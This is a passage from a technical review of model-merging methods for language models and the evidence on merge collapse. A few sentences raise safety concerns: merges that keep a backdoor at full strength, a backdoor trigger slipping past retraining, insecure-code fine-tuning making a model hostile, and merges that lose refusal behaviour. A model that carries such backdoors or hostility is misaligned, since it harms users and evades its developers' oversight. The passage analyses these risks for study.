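| WNLI: what a pronoun refers to | 84.5 | 12.7 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 48.1 |

The merged model performed worse than each specialist on that specialist's task. The drop was very small for sentiment but severe for two other tasks. These losses are relative to the specialists, not the base model, so they don't show what share of the gain from fine-tuning the merged model kept.

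Cao and colleagues also drew 25 random groups of eight from a public collection of LoRA adapters for the model Mistral-7B and merged each group with three methods. In about two thirds of the groups, the score on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of its original adapters. A few tasks improved, however. In one group, plain averaging raised the score on one task by 17% and lowered it on another by 78%.

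Cao and colleagues conclude that collapse depends on the tasks and hardly at all on the method. They used an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance. The effect of the task was highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶ on GLUE and 10⁻⁷ on the adapters), and the effect of the method was not (p = 0.575 and 0.987). But they tested each factor separately, so the large differences between tasks counted as noise when they tested the methods. DARE's heavy losses on GLUE show that a method can matter a great deal. It is safer to conclude only that the tasks that collapsed did so under all five methods.

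### A misleading test set

Each WNLI question has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. The merged 14B model scored 12.7%, and losing a skill should not by itself put a model so far below guessing.

The likely cause is that some sentences appear in both the training set and the development set with opposite answers, as Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) warn in *GLUE*. A model that has memorised the training answers will therefore get those development questions wrong. Cao and colleagues' WNLI scores are all multiples of 1/71, which is consistent with their using the development set of 71 examples. The specialists had evidently learned enough about pronouns to overcome this problem, but the merged model may have retained mostly the memorised answers.

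WNLI already had a poor reputation. It has only 634 training examples, and Nangia and Bowman (2019) noted in *Human vs. Muppet* that no system on the public GLUE leaderboard had beaten always giving the most common answer. The original BERT evaluation excluded it.

This one task, WNLI, inflates the averages. Without it, the mean loss from plain averaging falls from 13.7% to 8.8% for the 3B model, from 17.4% to 9.2% for the 7B model and from 19.0% to 9.6% for the 14B model. Most of the apparent trend for bigger models to merge worse also disappears.

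On QQP, by contrast, the percentage measure understates the damage. About 63% of the question pairs are not duplicates, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 63%. The merged models scored 62.4% to 63.2%, which means they had lost essentially the whole skill, yet the measure shows a loss of less than 30%. Performance does collapse on one or two of the eight tasks, but scores on most of the others fall by a few percent.

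### What distinguishes the tasks that collapse

If conflicting weight changes cause the damage, measures of conflict should predict it. Cao and colleagues tested this on all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists, with four measures:

- the total difference between the two task vectors, divided by their total size
- the share of weights that the two models moved in opposite directions
- the size of the differences at those weights only, again divided by the total size
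- the cosine similarity of the two task vectors

None of these measures correlated significantly with the loss under any of the five methods. For plain averaging, the p-values ranged from 0.098 to 0.460. This suggests that the measures predict the loss poorly, but 28 pairs are too few to prove that conflict between weights is harmless.

A fifth measure, the distance between the specialists' hidden states, did better. A hidden state is the list of numbers a layer produces as the network processes an input. Cao and colleagues ran the specialists on the same few examples from every task and compared their hidden states in the last layer. Pairs with more similar hidden states lost less when merged (p = 0.001 for plain averaging), and the correlation was significant for every method except DARE.

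WNLI could account for much of this result on GLUE, since its specialist had by far the most unusual hidden states and the most distorted score. The adapters provide a fairer test. In one group, the adapter whose hidden states differed most from the others' lost 70.8% under TIES. Cao and colleagues replaced it with more compatible adapters in two versions of the group, and the worst loss fell to 17.8% in one and 19.1% in the other. Differences in hidden states don't predict every failure, however. In another group, two tasks lost 30% and 40% under plain averaging, although their hidden states were closer to the others' than those of several tasks that merged well.

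Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on how well any merge can preserve hidden states. Let Δ be the largest distance between the hidden states of any two constituents, averaged over inputs as a root mean square. A merged model cannot be close to both members of that pair. By the triangle inequality, it must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, so

worst squared distance from a constituent ≥ Δ²/4

They also show that some weighted average of the constituents stays within d/(2(d + 1)) × Δ², where d is the number of values in the hidden state. For a large model this is about Δ²/2. In the theorem, the minimum is Δ²/4 and the higher figure is a level that a merge can reach, but their introduction presents the higher figure as the minimum.

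The lower limit applies to any single network, however it was produced, which weakens it as an explanation of collapse. A model trained on all eight tasks together could do well on each of them with hidden states unlike any specialist's. The distance also covers inputs from every task, and a sentiment specialist's hidden states on pronoun questions have no bearing on its skill at sentiment. The upper limit also requires that every weighted average of the constituents has a low training loss and that hidden states average along with the weights. Models that met these conditions would be unlikely to collapse. The measurements of hidden states are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

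### Longer training makes worse constituents

Further fine-tuning can improve specialist models but make their merge worse. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned a CLIP image model on eight tasks and the language model T5 on seven, for 2 to 2,048 steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the image specialists improved from 88.4% to 90.0% on their own tasks, but their task-arithmetic merge fell from 72.7% to 69.8%. Over the same range, the T5 specialists gained 3.7 points and their task-arithmetic merge lost 3.7.

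Plain averaging was the exception when Horoi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. Its accuracy did not fall with longer training, though it stayed low, at 65.9% for the images. Task arithmetic differs from averaging only in its tuned coefficient, so its lead of four to seven points suggests that shrinkage causes a good part of averaging's loss. Longer training also tends to lengthen the task vectors, which may have offset some of the shrinkage. With LoRA adapters, the accuracy of plain averaging did fall, from 65.4% at 128 steps to 60.3% at 2,048.

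Horoi and colleagues attribute the damage to memorisation. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the training examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss, so later training went mostly into fitting them. To measure memorisation, they trained 40 models per dataset, each with different examples left out, and compared confidence in the right answer between models that had trained on an example and models that had not. For the hardest examples, the difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048 steps, while for the easiest it never exceeded 0.01.

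Merging then erased much of what the specialists had memorised. More than half of the training examples that a specialist got right and the merged model got wrong came from the hardest 30%. Some hard examples are mislabelled, and on the first view merging should improve the model by making it forget those. But hard examples were also useful, because the merged models became worse when Horoi and colleagues removed even the hardest 1% from the training data.

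Kozodoi and colleagues, at Amazon, found that longer training had a stronger effect on plain averages of LoRA adapters. They merged specialists in mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety. With the 4B model, the average scored 64.8% in mathematics when each specialist had trained for a quarter of its own best length, and 20.3% at five times that best length. Only the safety specialist had trained to refuse harmful requests, and the merged model's refusal rate peaked at 25.5% before falling to 6.0%. Longer training made TIES worse in Horoi and colleagues' tests but better in these, perhaps because the Amazon team used larger models and higher-rank adapters.

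Even with each specialist at its own best length, the average could score below the base model. In mathematics, the 4B base scored 61.6%, the specialist 78.0% and the average 45.6%. Dilution alone cannot explain this, since a weaker version of a useful change should still beat no change, so the other specialists must have actively harmed the model's mathematics. Yet the same merge improved on the multilingual specialist, scoring 60.4% on the multilingual test against 54.9% for the specialist and 54.1% for the base.

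### Adding more specialists

The shrinkage formula implies that each specialist keeps less of what it learned in fine-tuning as more models are averaged. Two recent analyses directly examine the effect of the number of models, and both find that adding models brings diminishing returns rather than a steady decline.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, treat each adapter's weight changes as random numbers with a mean of zero, a variance σ² and a correlation ρ between any two adapters. For an equal average of n adapters, the variance of the merged changes is

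σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

This is the earlier formula for correlated errors, except that the random part now includes each specialist's skill. If ρ is zero, the average of a very large number of specialists is the base model. The quantity that measures how well averaging works for repeated runs therefore measures how much skill it removes from specialists.

Wang, Xu and colleagues read the formula as a limit on useful merging, because each new adapter changes the variance less than the one before. In their experiments, performance levels off after about four to six adapters. With an evolutionary merging method called GENOME, the score on a mathematics test rose from 11.8% with two adapters to 15.8% with four, and was 15.4% with ten. The version published in 2026 extends the tests from 12 benchmarks to 19. GENOME and the other method they tested use validation data to search for a good combination,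 so they can reduce the influence of a harmful adapter, which a plain average cannot do.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, present what looks like the opposite result. They trained specialists in nine fields of mathematics, science and code from Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, and evaluated 10,866 merges, including plain averages. The mean loss fell as they added specialists, roughly as

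loss = floor + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of specialists and A and b are fitted constants. Most of the improvement came with the first five or six.

These means cover many combinations of specialists, including those without the specialist for the field under test. A chemistry specialist alone is poor at algebra, so adding others helps on average. The algebra specialist could still get worse at algebra without the mean showing it. Their theory also explains where the curve levels off. As k grows, the merge approaches the base model plus the *mean* task vector, which contains only what the specialists have in common. All of these specialists learned from worked solutions, and the mathematics and science ones learned at least partly from the same model, DeepSeek-R1, so they probably had a good deal in common.

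### The reply from repeated runs

Defenders of averaging can answer that most of this evidence concerns specialists, and that repeated runs on one task avoid most of the loss. The interference functional supports them. For K task vectors of length 1, with a cosine similarity of c between each pair and equal curvature in every direction, an equal average gives

Ω = (1 − 1/K)(1 − c)

If the runs made identical changes, c would be 1 and averaging would preserve the whole gain. For specialists whose changes are orthogonal, c is 0 and the gain that remains after averaging shrinks toward zero as K grows.

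Actual runs lie in between, and they seem to do better than the formula predicts. The four runs that Khan and colleagues averaged had a cosine similarity of 0.42, which gives Ω = 0.75 × 0.58, or about 0.44. By this measure the average should have lost 44% of the gain from fine-tuning, yet its accuracy was 0.3 points higher than that of its members. Much of what averaging removes from repeated runs was never useful, but the functional counts every departure from a run's weights as damage, including departures from that run's own errors.

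Training the specialists on overlapping tasks can also reduce the damage. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that raising a code specialist's share of a merge cut accuracy on a mathematics test from about 85% to below 50%, and that training each constituent on a mixture of the tasks eased the trade-off. Every constituent then has some of each skill, so averaging dilutes each skill less. But averaging would also preserve any defect that the mixture teaches, because all the constituents would learn it.

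## The view that conflicts between models can be removed before merging

Other researchers accept that fine-tuned models interfere with one another, but they blame the plain mean, which treats every weight change alike, regardless of its size or whether it conflicts with the other models' changes. They argue that developers can first remove the interfering changes from the task vectors, then combine what is left at closer to full strength.

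### Adding and subtracting task vectors

The simplest alternative to a mean is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced along with the task vector itself. It adds up the task vectors of n constituents and multiplies the total by one merge coefficient λ:

merged model = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n, task arithmetic is the plain average. A larger λ undoes some of the dilution but increases the overlap between tasks, so the method works best when, as Song and Zheng put it, different tasks occupy roughly orthogonal parts of weight space. Task arithmetic does not resolve sign conflicts. Changing λ scales the combined change without altering its direction, so whatever cancels in the average also cancels in the sum.

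Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted task vectors, as in their experiment with GPT-2 and toxic comments. Subtracting vectors for image tasks substantially reduced accuracy on those tasks, with little loss on ImageNet. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) scores such edits by how far accuracy on the target task falls while a control task keeps at least 95% of its performance. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) lists later uses of subtraction against untruthful answers, social bias and hallucination.

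Subtraction supplies the opposite weight change required to cancel a defect, so that change doesn't have to come from another constituent. But someone must already know about the defect and fine-tune a separate model to show it. The weight change that produces the defect in that model must also be close to the one that produces it in the constituent. Suppose the two changes have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of c. The best coefficient is then c, and subtraction leaves a change √(1 − c²) times as long as the original, which is 44% for c = 0.9 and 87% for c = 0.5.

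### TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, trace interference to two causes. One is redundancy: a change that matters to one model gets averaged with small, unimportant changes that the other models made to the same weight. The other is sign conflict. Their method, TIES (short for trim, elect sign and merge), has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues found that specialists in eleven tasks performed about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes, so the others seemed safe to discard.
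2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total. The direction with more total movement wins, so one large change can outvote two small ones.
3. **Merge.** For each weight, average only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign. Zeros and opposing entries then can't shrink the result.

The last operation multiplies the merged changes by a coefficient λ and adds them to the base model. For developers with no validation data to tune on, Yadav and colleagues recommend keeping the top 20% and setting λ to 1.

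Here is the method applied to three models and four weights, keeping the top half of each task vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Change in B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Change in C | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Plain mean | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| TIES, before scaling | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |

Trimming leaves A with (0.6, −0.3, 0, 0), B with (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0) and C with (0, 0.5, 0, 0.9). The totals for the four weights are 1.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.9, so the elected sign is positive for every weight except the third, which returns to its base value. TIES averages 0.6 and 0.5 for the first weight. For the second, it drops A's −0.3 and averages 0.4 and 0.5.

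On the second weight, TIES stays close to the change that the majority of models learned, but it lands further from model A than plain averaging does. Fine-tuning had moved this weight to −0.3 in model A. The plain mean is 0.5 away from that value, and the TIES result is 0.75 away.

Only C changed the fourth weight. The plain mean cuts that change to a third, while TIES keeps it at its full size of 0.9. This is useful if the change carries C's special skill, but harmful if it carries a backdoor that averaging would have diluted. TIES uses only the size and sign of a change, which don't show whether the change is useful. It shrinks a defect only if the defect's weight changes are small enough to trim or the other models' changes outweigh them in the opposite direction.

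The more models are merged, the more likely it is that several of them change the same weight. If each model kept a random fifth of its changes, the chance that no other model kept a change to the same weight would be 64% with three models and 21% with eight. Where several models did keep changes to the same weight, TIES would average only those in the same direction.

### DARE

DARE, short for drop and rescale, is the method of *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023). It goes through a task vector and sets each entry to zero with probability p, regardless of its size. It then divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. An entry δ therefore has an expected value of

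(1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) + p × 0 = δ

In expectation DARE changes nothing, and an average of task vectors treated this way has the same expected value as the plain average. A single draw can look very different. With p = 0.5, a coin toss decides the fate of each entry, and the survivors double. In the four-weight example, one possible draw is

- A: (1.2, −0.6, 0, 0)
- B: (0, 0.8, −0.1, 0)
- C: (0, 1.0, 0, 1.8)
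- mean: (0.4, 0.4, −0.03, 0.6)

C's lone change contributes 0.6 in this draw and would contribute nothing if it had been dropped, so its expected contribution is still 0.3. The second weight still has a sign conflict because DARE does not take signs into account and only makes collisions rarer. With p = 0.9, two opposing entries both survive 1% of the time, but every surviving entry is scaled to ten times its original size.

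DARE can work despite this randomness because each unit in a network adds up many inputs. Suppose the changes to m weights each shift a unit's output by the same amount in the same direction. With p = 0.9, the random error in their total is 3/√m of the total, which is 150% for four weights but 3% for 10,000. Measurements in *Language Models are Super Mario* support this reasoning. With 90% of the changes dropped, the values that each layer produced for each word had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original values. Dropping entries without rescaling usually gave worse results, and the gap widened as p rose.

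The random error is also proportional to the size of the weight changes, so DARE is riskier for models that moved far from the base. This may partly explain its heavy losses in Cao and colleagues' experiments. If a specialist behaves almost the same after losing 90% of its changes, it presumably keeps its defects along with its skills. DARE reduces the overlap between models' changes but doesn't select against bad ones. Developers often combine it with TIES, replacing trimming with random dropping before electing signs.

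### The original evidence for TIES

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on two CLIP image models with eight tasks each, two sizes of the language model T5 with seven tasks each, and a larger language model, T0-3B, with eleven tasks. They fine-tuned T0-3B with (IA)³, which trains only small sets of numbers that rescale the model's internal values. The scores below are average accuracies after tuning the coefficients of task arithmetic and TIES on validation data.

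| Model | Specialists (%) | Plain average (%) | Task arithmetic (%) | TIES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B | 71.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| T5-base | 82.8 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
| T5-large | 88.8 | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES did best of the three merges for all five models, though it stayed 5 to 17 points below the specialists. But task arithmetic, which does nothing about conflicts except adjust one coefficient, achieved most of TIES's gain over plain averaging for each model. On T5-large, tuning that coefficient gained 13.7 points, and switching to TIES gained another 3.6.

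Yadav and colleagues also removed one component of TIES at a time. On validation data, the full method scored 74.5% for T5-base and 70.7% for T0-3B. These scores fell by 1.4 and 1.1 points without the elected signs, by 1.9 and 3.2 points when the final mean included the zeros left by trimming, and by 2.5 and 5.2 points when λ was fixed at 1. Restoring the size of the changes thus mattered more than resolving sign conflicts.

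TIES might improve further with better signs. Yadav and colleagues trained one T0-3B model on all eleven tasks together and gave TIES the signs of that model's weight changes. TIES then scored 72.0%, compared with 66.4% using elected signs and 73.1% for the jointly trained model. That score is an upper limit, and the method isn't practical because anyone with the jointly trained model has no need to merge. When they instead estimated the signs from 32 examples per task, the score rose from 66.4% to 67.7% at best.

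Another test flipped signs within a single specialist, without merging. Each of the largest 20% or 30% of its changes was flipped with some probability. Performance fell steadily as that probability rose, and the drop was catastrophic at the high end. Flipping the remaining, smaller changes had little effect. So the direction of the large changes matters more than that of the small ones, which supports trimming the small ones. But flipping is harsher than averaging. Flipping a change leaves the weight twice as far from its fine-tuned value as deleting the change would, whereas averaging a change of 0.6 with one of −0.1 only shrinks it to 0.25. The test therefore doesn't settle whether sign conflicts between real models cause merges to fail.

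#### Conflicts between models trained on the same task

Sign conflicts also occur between models fine-tuned on the same task. For each of three tasks, Yadav and colleagues downloaded ten BERT models that different people had fine-tuned. Within each task, the models' weight changes conflicted about as often as those of models trained on different tasks. With little trimming, almost 80% of the weights had a conflict. Yadav and colleagues suspect that large networks have many sets of weights that could do the same job, and that separate runs push the same weights in different directions.

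This finding casts doubt on the idea that opposite signs are harmful in themselves, because averaging repeated runs often works well. If the opposing changes are independent noise, averaging helps by cancelling them, and TIES would prevent that. Suppose each of ten runs moves a weight by +a or −a at random. The plain average typically has a size of about 0.32a. TIES averages only the changes with the more common sign, so its result has size a unless the signs are evenly split.

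In practice TIES did well on these models, but task arithmetic, which leaves all the sign conflicts in, again achieved nearly all of the same improvement over plain averaging. On RTE, TIES scored 72.2%, task arithmetic 71.8%, an ensemble 70.8% and plain averaging 59.9%. On MRPC, the scores were 86.8%, 86.0%, 86.0% and 78.2%, in the same order.

### A test on public language models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide the strongest evidence against these methods in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They took four language models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. For each, they downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions, including models for mathematics, Italian, home automation and judging business pitches, and some modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. They merged 15 random groups of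 each size (two, four, six, eight and ten models), as well as all twelve, and tested the results on sixteen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

They compared six methods: task arithmetic, TIES, Model Stock, TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting. Model Stock moves the average towards the base model when the constituent models disagree. The last three methods break each matrix of changes into separate directions. TSV-Merge makes the directions from different models orthogonal, Iso-C gives the combined directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak directions after another method has merged the models. The table gives the mean difference in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points.

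| Method | Two models | Twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains of any size. Its merges of six or more models all beat the base model, and its merges of all twelve also beat the best individual fine-tuned model for three of the four bases. Adding Subspace Boosting improved results slightly with twelve models but made them much worse with two.

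The method that Hitit and colleagues call task arithmetic was in effect plain averaging, because their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models and they set the coefficient to 1. When they turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as the coefficient rose. Their result therefore favours the simplest merge. It also supports the idea that averaging cancels errors, since merging the twelve models produced a small improvement even though only a quarter of them beat their base and on average they scored 1.11 points below it.

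However, the benchmarks tested general ability, so they favored merges that stayed close to a good base model. They did not test whether the pitch-judging model's skill survived merging. A method that restored every specialist's changes to full strength could preserve such skills and still score badly on these benchmarks.

### Tuning, scale and the choice of models

#### Tuning

Defenders of TIES can first point out that the result depended heavily on its merge coefficient. An earlier version of the experiments, *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (2025), reported that TIES merges of twelve models scored 4.32 points below the base on average, and 8.32 points below for the larger Llama. The 2026 version sets the coefficient to 0.1, and the loss becomes a gain of 0.13 points.

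The four-weight example suggests why such a small coefficient helped. Suppose twelve task vectors have equal lengths and no two of them change the same weight. Their plain average is 0.29 times as long as one of them. TIES without trimming keeps every change at full size, so its combined change is 3.5 times as long as one vector. Hitit and colleagues similarly propose that trimming and sign election isolate large changes that encode no common skill and then stop them from cancelling.

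A coefficient of 0.1 cuts a change that only one model made to a tenth of its size, close to the twelfth that averaging would leave. But it also cuts changes shared by all twelve models to a tenth, while averaging leaves those intact. This may be why TIES scored so close to the base model. Hitit and colleagues also chose the coefficient by merging twelve models, then used it for groups of every size. When they merged two models, TIES kept at most a tenth of each change, while averaging kept half.

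TIES does better in some comparisons that tune every method and test the specialists' own skills. *CAMFT* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) merged seven specialists trained from a Llama model with one billion weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, plain averaging scored 0.368, DARE 0.378, task arithmetic 0.388 and TIES 0.418. But *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage when merging five specialists trained from larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, TIES scored 64.7% and task arithmetic 65.1%. On Gemma 2 9B, TIES scored 68.8% and task arithmetic 69.1%. On Llama, TIES was 3.5 points better than task arithmetic at mathematics and 4.4 points worse at following instructions.

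#### Scale

Perhaps the methods need larger models than Hitit and colleagues used. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) compares averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES, merging up to eight PaLM 2 models of 1 to 64 billion weights. The fine-tuned models always merged better when their base model had already been trained to follow instructions. But Hitit and colleagues used instruction-trained bases in their Llama tests, so a lack of that training can't explain TIES's poor results there.

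Kozodoi and colleagues compared task arithmetic with a more elaborate method, a combination of DARE and TIES, on three sizes of Qwen 3.5, choosing the best training length for each method. Task arithmetic's lead grew with model size, from 1.8 points on the smallest model to 6.7 on the middle one and 7.2 on the largest.

#### Choice of models

The most convincing defence of TIES is that it is designed to preserve the strengths of specialists, and a random collection of public models may have few worth preserving. Hitit and colleagues found much less trouble when they merged three mathematics and three medical models. With nearly every method, the merge of all six did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models. This shows that TIES can work with clearly defined specialists, though task arithmetic worked as well.

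The length of training also matters. Kozodoi and colleagues found that larger models needed longer-trained specialists to get the best results from methods that discard changes. Choosing the training length that suited the merge, rather than the one that was best for each specialist alone, raised task arithmetic's score by 2.2 to 4.1 points and that of DARE with TIES by 1.0 to 3.6, but did not change which method ranked higher. People who download finished models cannot choose the training length.

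### Preventing conflict during fine-tuning

If editing finished task vectors has limited success, developers can instead train models so that their changes conflict less. Two papers from 2026 report gains from this approach, one by controlling which changes each model may make and the other by retraining finished specialists before the merge.

#### Giving each task its own coordinates

Conflict-aware mergeable fine-tuning (CAMFT) sets in advance where each specialist may change the model. Zhou and colleagues factor every weight matrix of the base model into input directions and output directions. Each pairing of an input direction with an output direction is a coordinate, and any change to the matrix can be written as one number per coordinate.

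Before fine-tuning, they run 500 examples from each task through the base model and calculate the gradient of the loss at every coordinate. The average size of the gradient shows how much the task depends on the coordinate, and its average signed value shows which way the task would push it. A coordinate has a high conflict score if many tasks depend on it and they would push it in different directions:

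conflict = how evenly the tasks share the coordinate × variance of their preferred directions

Each task then gets 10% of the coordinates, mainly ones that matter to it and have little conflict. Each of the most conflicted coordinates goes to only one task. Developers can then fine-tune the specialists separately and merge them with any method.

On the seven tasks, TIES merges of CAMFT specialists scored 0.464, compared with 0.418 for merges of specialists made by ordinary fine-tuning of all weights and 0.442 for MergOPT, a training method that simulates the disturbance of merging. The CAMFT specialists scored slightly lower on their own tasks than ordinary ones (0.557 against 0.569), but kept 83.3% of their performance after merging, while the ordinary ones kept 73.5%. With plain averaging, CAMFT raised the merged score by less, from 0.368 to 0.389.

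The information about conflicts seems essential. When Zhou and colleagues assigned coordinates by importance alone, the merged score fell to 0.395, below the score for ordinary fine-tuning. It fell to 0.376 when the coordinates were chosen at random. Giving each task 30% of the coordinates instead of 10% also lowered the merged score, to 0.388, although the specialists themselves still did well.

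CAMFT requires all the tasks to be known before training begins, so it can't help with models already published. It also doesn't distinguish skills from defects. If a task's data teach a shortcut, the specialist learns the shortcut in coordinates chosen to keep other models from interfering with it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a merged model may inherit or combine unwanted behaviour from the models it was made from.

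#### Retraining specialists before the merge

Ramesh and colleagues start from finished specialists and train each one a little further before merging. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model its own task but puts no limit on how the changes affect other inputs. In their method, Resolving Interference, each specialist learns to do two things at once:

- on inputs from its own task, match the predictions it made before the extra training
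- on inputs from the other tasks, match the base model's predictions

The loss is the sum of the two mismatches. The method needs example inputs from every task but not the correct answers. The language models took only 500 training steps each.

Ramesh and colleagues measured interference among eight image specialists. The specialist in reading house numbers scored 97.6% on its own task. Its score fell to 41.0% when they added the other seven task vectors at full strength, but only to 94.9% when they added the retrained versions of those seven. The house-number model was the same both times, so the improvement came entirely from making the other models' changes less disruptive.

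The gains in complete merges were smaller. Ramesh and colleagues combined specialists in following instructions, code, mathematics, safety and multilingual questions, using five merging methods with and without the extra training:

| Merge | Llama 3.1 8B: before (%) | After (%) | Gemma 2 9B: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 65.1 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| TIES | 64.7 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
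| Best of five methods | 66.0 | 68.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 |

The best merges exceeded the specialists' averages of 66.5% and 68.6%. The merges' scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the extra training used the test questions, though not their answers. In a check on image models, extra training raised one merge from 85.4% to 88.7% with test inputs and to 88.0% with separate validation inputs, so most of the gain remained.

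Resolving Interference could remove some defects as a side effect. If fine-tuning on insecure code made a model hostile in ordinary conversation, and conversation was one of the other tasks, the extra training would move its conversational answers back towards the base model's. But the same training would preserve the model's tendency to write insecure code, because it trains each specialist to keep its behaviour on its own task. A backdoor could fall outside both constraints if its trigger never appeared in the example inputs.

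## Whether opposite signs cause merges to fail

TIES treats sign conflict as one of the two main causes of damage in a merge. Song and Zheng still advise developers to watch the rate of sign conflict as an early warning. But Cao and colleagues tried four measures of weight conflict, and none predicted which pairs of specialists would lose the most. In a larger set of merges from October 2026, those with more sign conflict were less likely to collapse.

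A merge can fail by losing the specialists' skills or by becoming far worse than the base model, and part of the dispute comes from confusing the two. If every change cancelled, the merge would be the base model, which works but lacks those skills. Cancellation therefore easily explains the first kind of failure, but it is much less obvious how it could cause the second.

### How often signs conflict by chance

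Two unrelated task vectors should disagree in sign on about half of their weights, just as two coins land differently half the time. If their entries behave like normally distributed random numbers and the vectors have a cosine similarity of c, then

share of weights with the same sign = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

Khan and colleagues applied this formula to specialists trained from their small text model. The mean cosine between specialists was 0.45. The formula predicts 65.0% sign agreement at that value, and they observed 66.5%. The signs therefore added almost no information beyond the cosine.

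A high conflict rate can therefore sound more alarming than it is. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that a supervised model and one trained by reinforcement learning conflict at 44.91% of the weights, slightly less than expected by chance.

### Measuring disagreement by variance

Counting signs also ignores how large the opposing changes are. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, instead measure disagreement by the variance of the constituents' changes to each weight:

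variance = mean of the squared changes − square of the mean change

They call the first term the total power and the second the signal power. Averaging keeps the signal power and removes the variance. For two constituents, this works out as follows.

| Changes to one weight | Total power | Signal power | Variance | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Cancellation |
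| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | One-sided change |
| (0.6, −0.1) | 0.185 | 0.0625 | 0.1225 | Mostly one-sided change |

To separate cancellation from one-sided change, Lee and colleagues add up the positive and negative changes separately, square the smaller total and multiply it by 2/K, where K is the number of constituents. The result, capped at the variance, is the cancellation, and the rest of the variance is one-sided change. In the last row the cancellation is only 0.01, or 8% of the variance, though counting signs would give the same result for that row as for the second. The distinction matters because a one-sided change may hold a skill that only one specialist has.

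They turn the variance into a warning score by treating it as independent noise. Averaging divides the variance of such noise by K, and a merge coefficient c scales what is left, which gives

score = c × √(variance / K)

This takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion weights, and it requires no test data. But it treats everything the specialists don't share as noise, including their separate skills.

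### Twenty-two merges

Lee and colleagues calculated the score for 22 merges of two to eight specialists from four model families. By default, they shrank every task vector to the length of the shortest, averaged the vectors, and multiplied the average by a merge coefficient of 1/K, where K is the number of specialists. A merge of two specialists therefore used only half of the average. They merged the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and left the attention layers, which pass information between words, at their base values.

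They judged the merges by their mean score on six tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. Seven merges were destructive, meaning they scored more than 10 points below the base or had become very poor at predicting ordinary text. The other fifteen were harmless, scoring at most about a point below the base. Five of the seven destructive merges exceeded a threshold of 0.0019, but no harmless merge did.

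They had set the threshold using nine of these merges, then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more before testing them. One of the fourteen, an early stage of one pair, is not among the 22. Twelve predictions were correct, which is better than chance, but always predicting "harmless" would have been correct for nine. Also, all seven destructive merges came from one model family, Qwen2.5.

The two wrong predictions were the two destructive merges below the threshold. They appear in the third and fourth rows of this selection.

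| Qwen2.5 specialists merged | Score × 1,000 | Cancellation as share of variance (%) | Base, mean of six tests (%) | Merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics + code, 7B | 4.25 | 29 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Japanese + biomedical, 1.5B | 5.19 | 34 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics + finance, 7B | 0.65 | 4 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Code + instruction-tuned code, 7B | 0.19 | 1 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Mathematics + code + instruction-following, 7B | 0.04 | 44 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
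| Eight specialists trained the same way, 7B | 0.003 | 72 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

The last two merges had the largest share of cancellation in this selection and did no harm, while the two with almost none collapsed.

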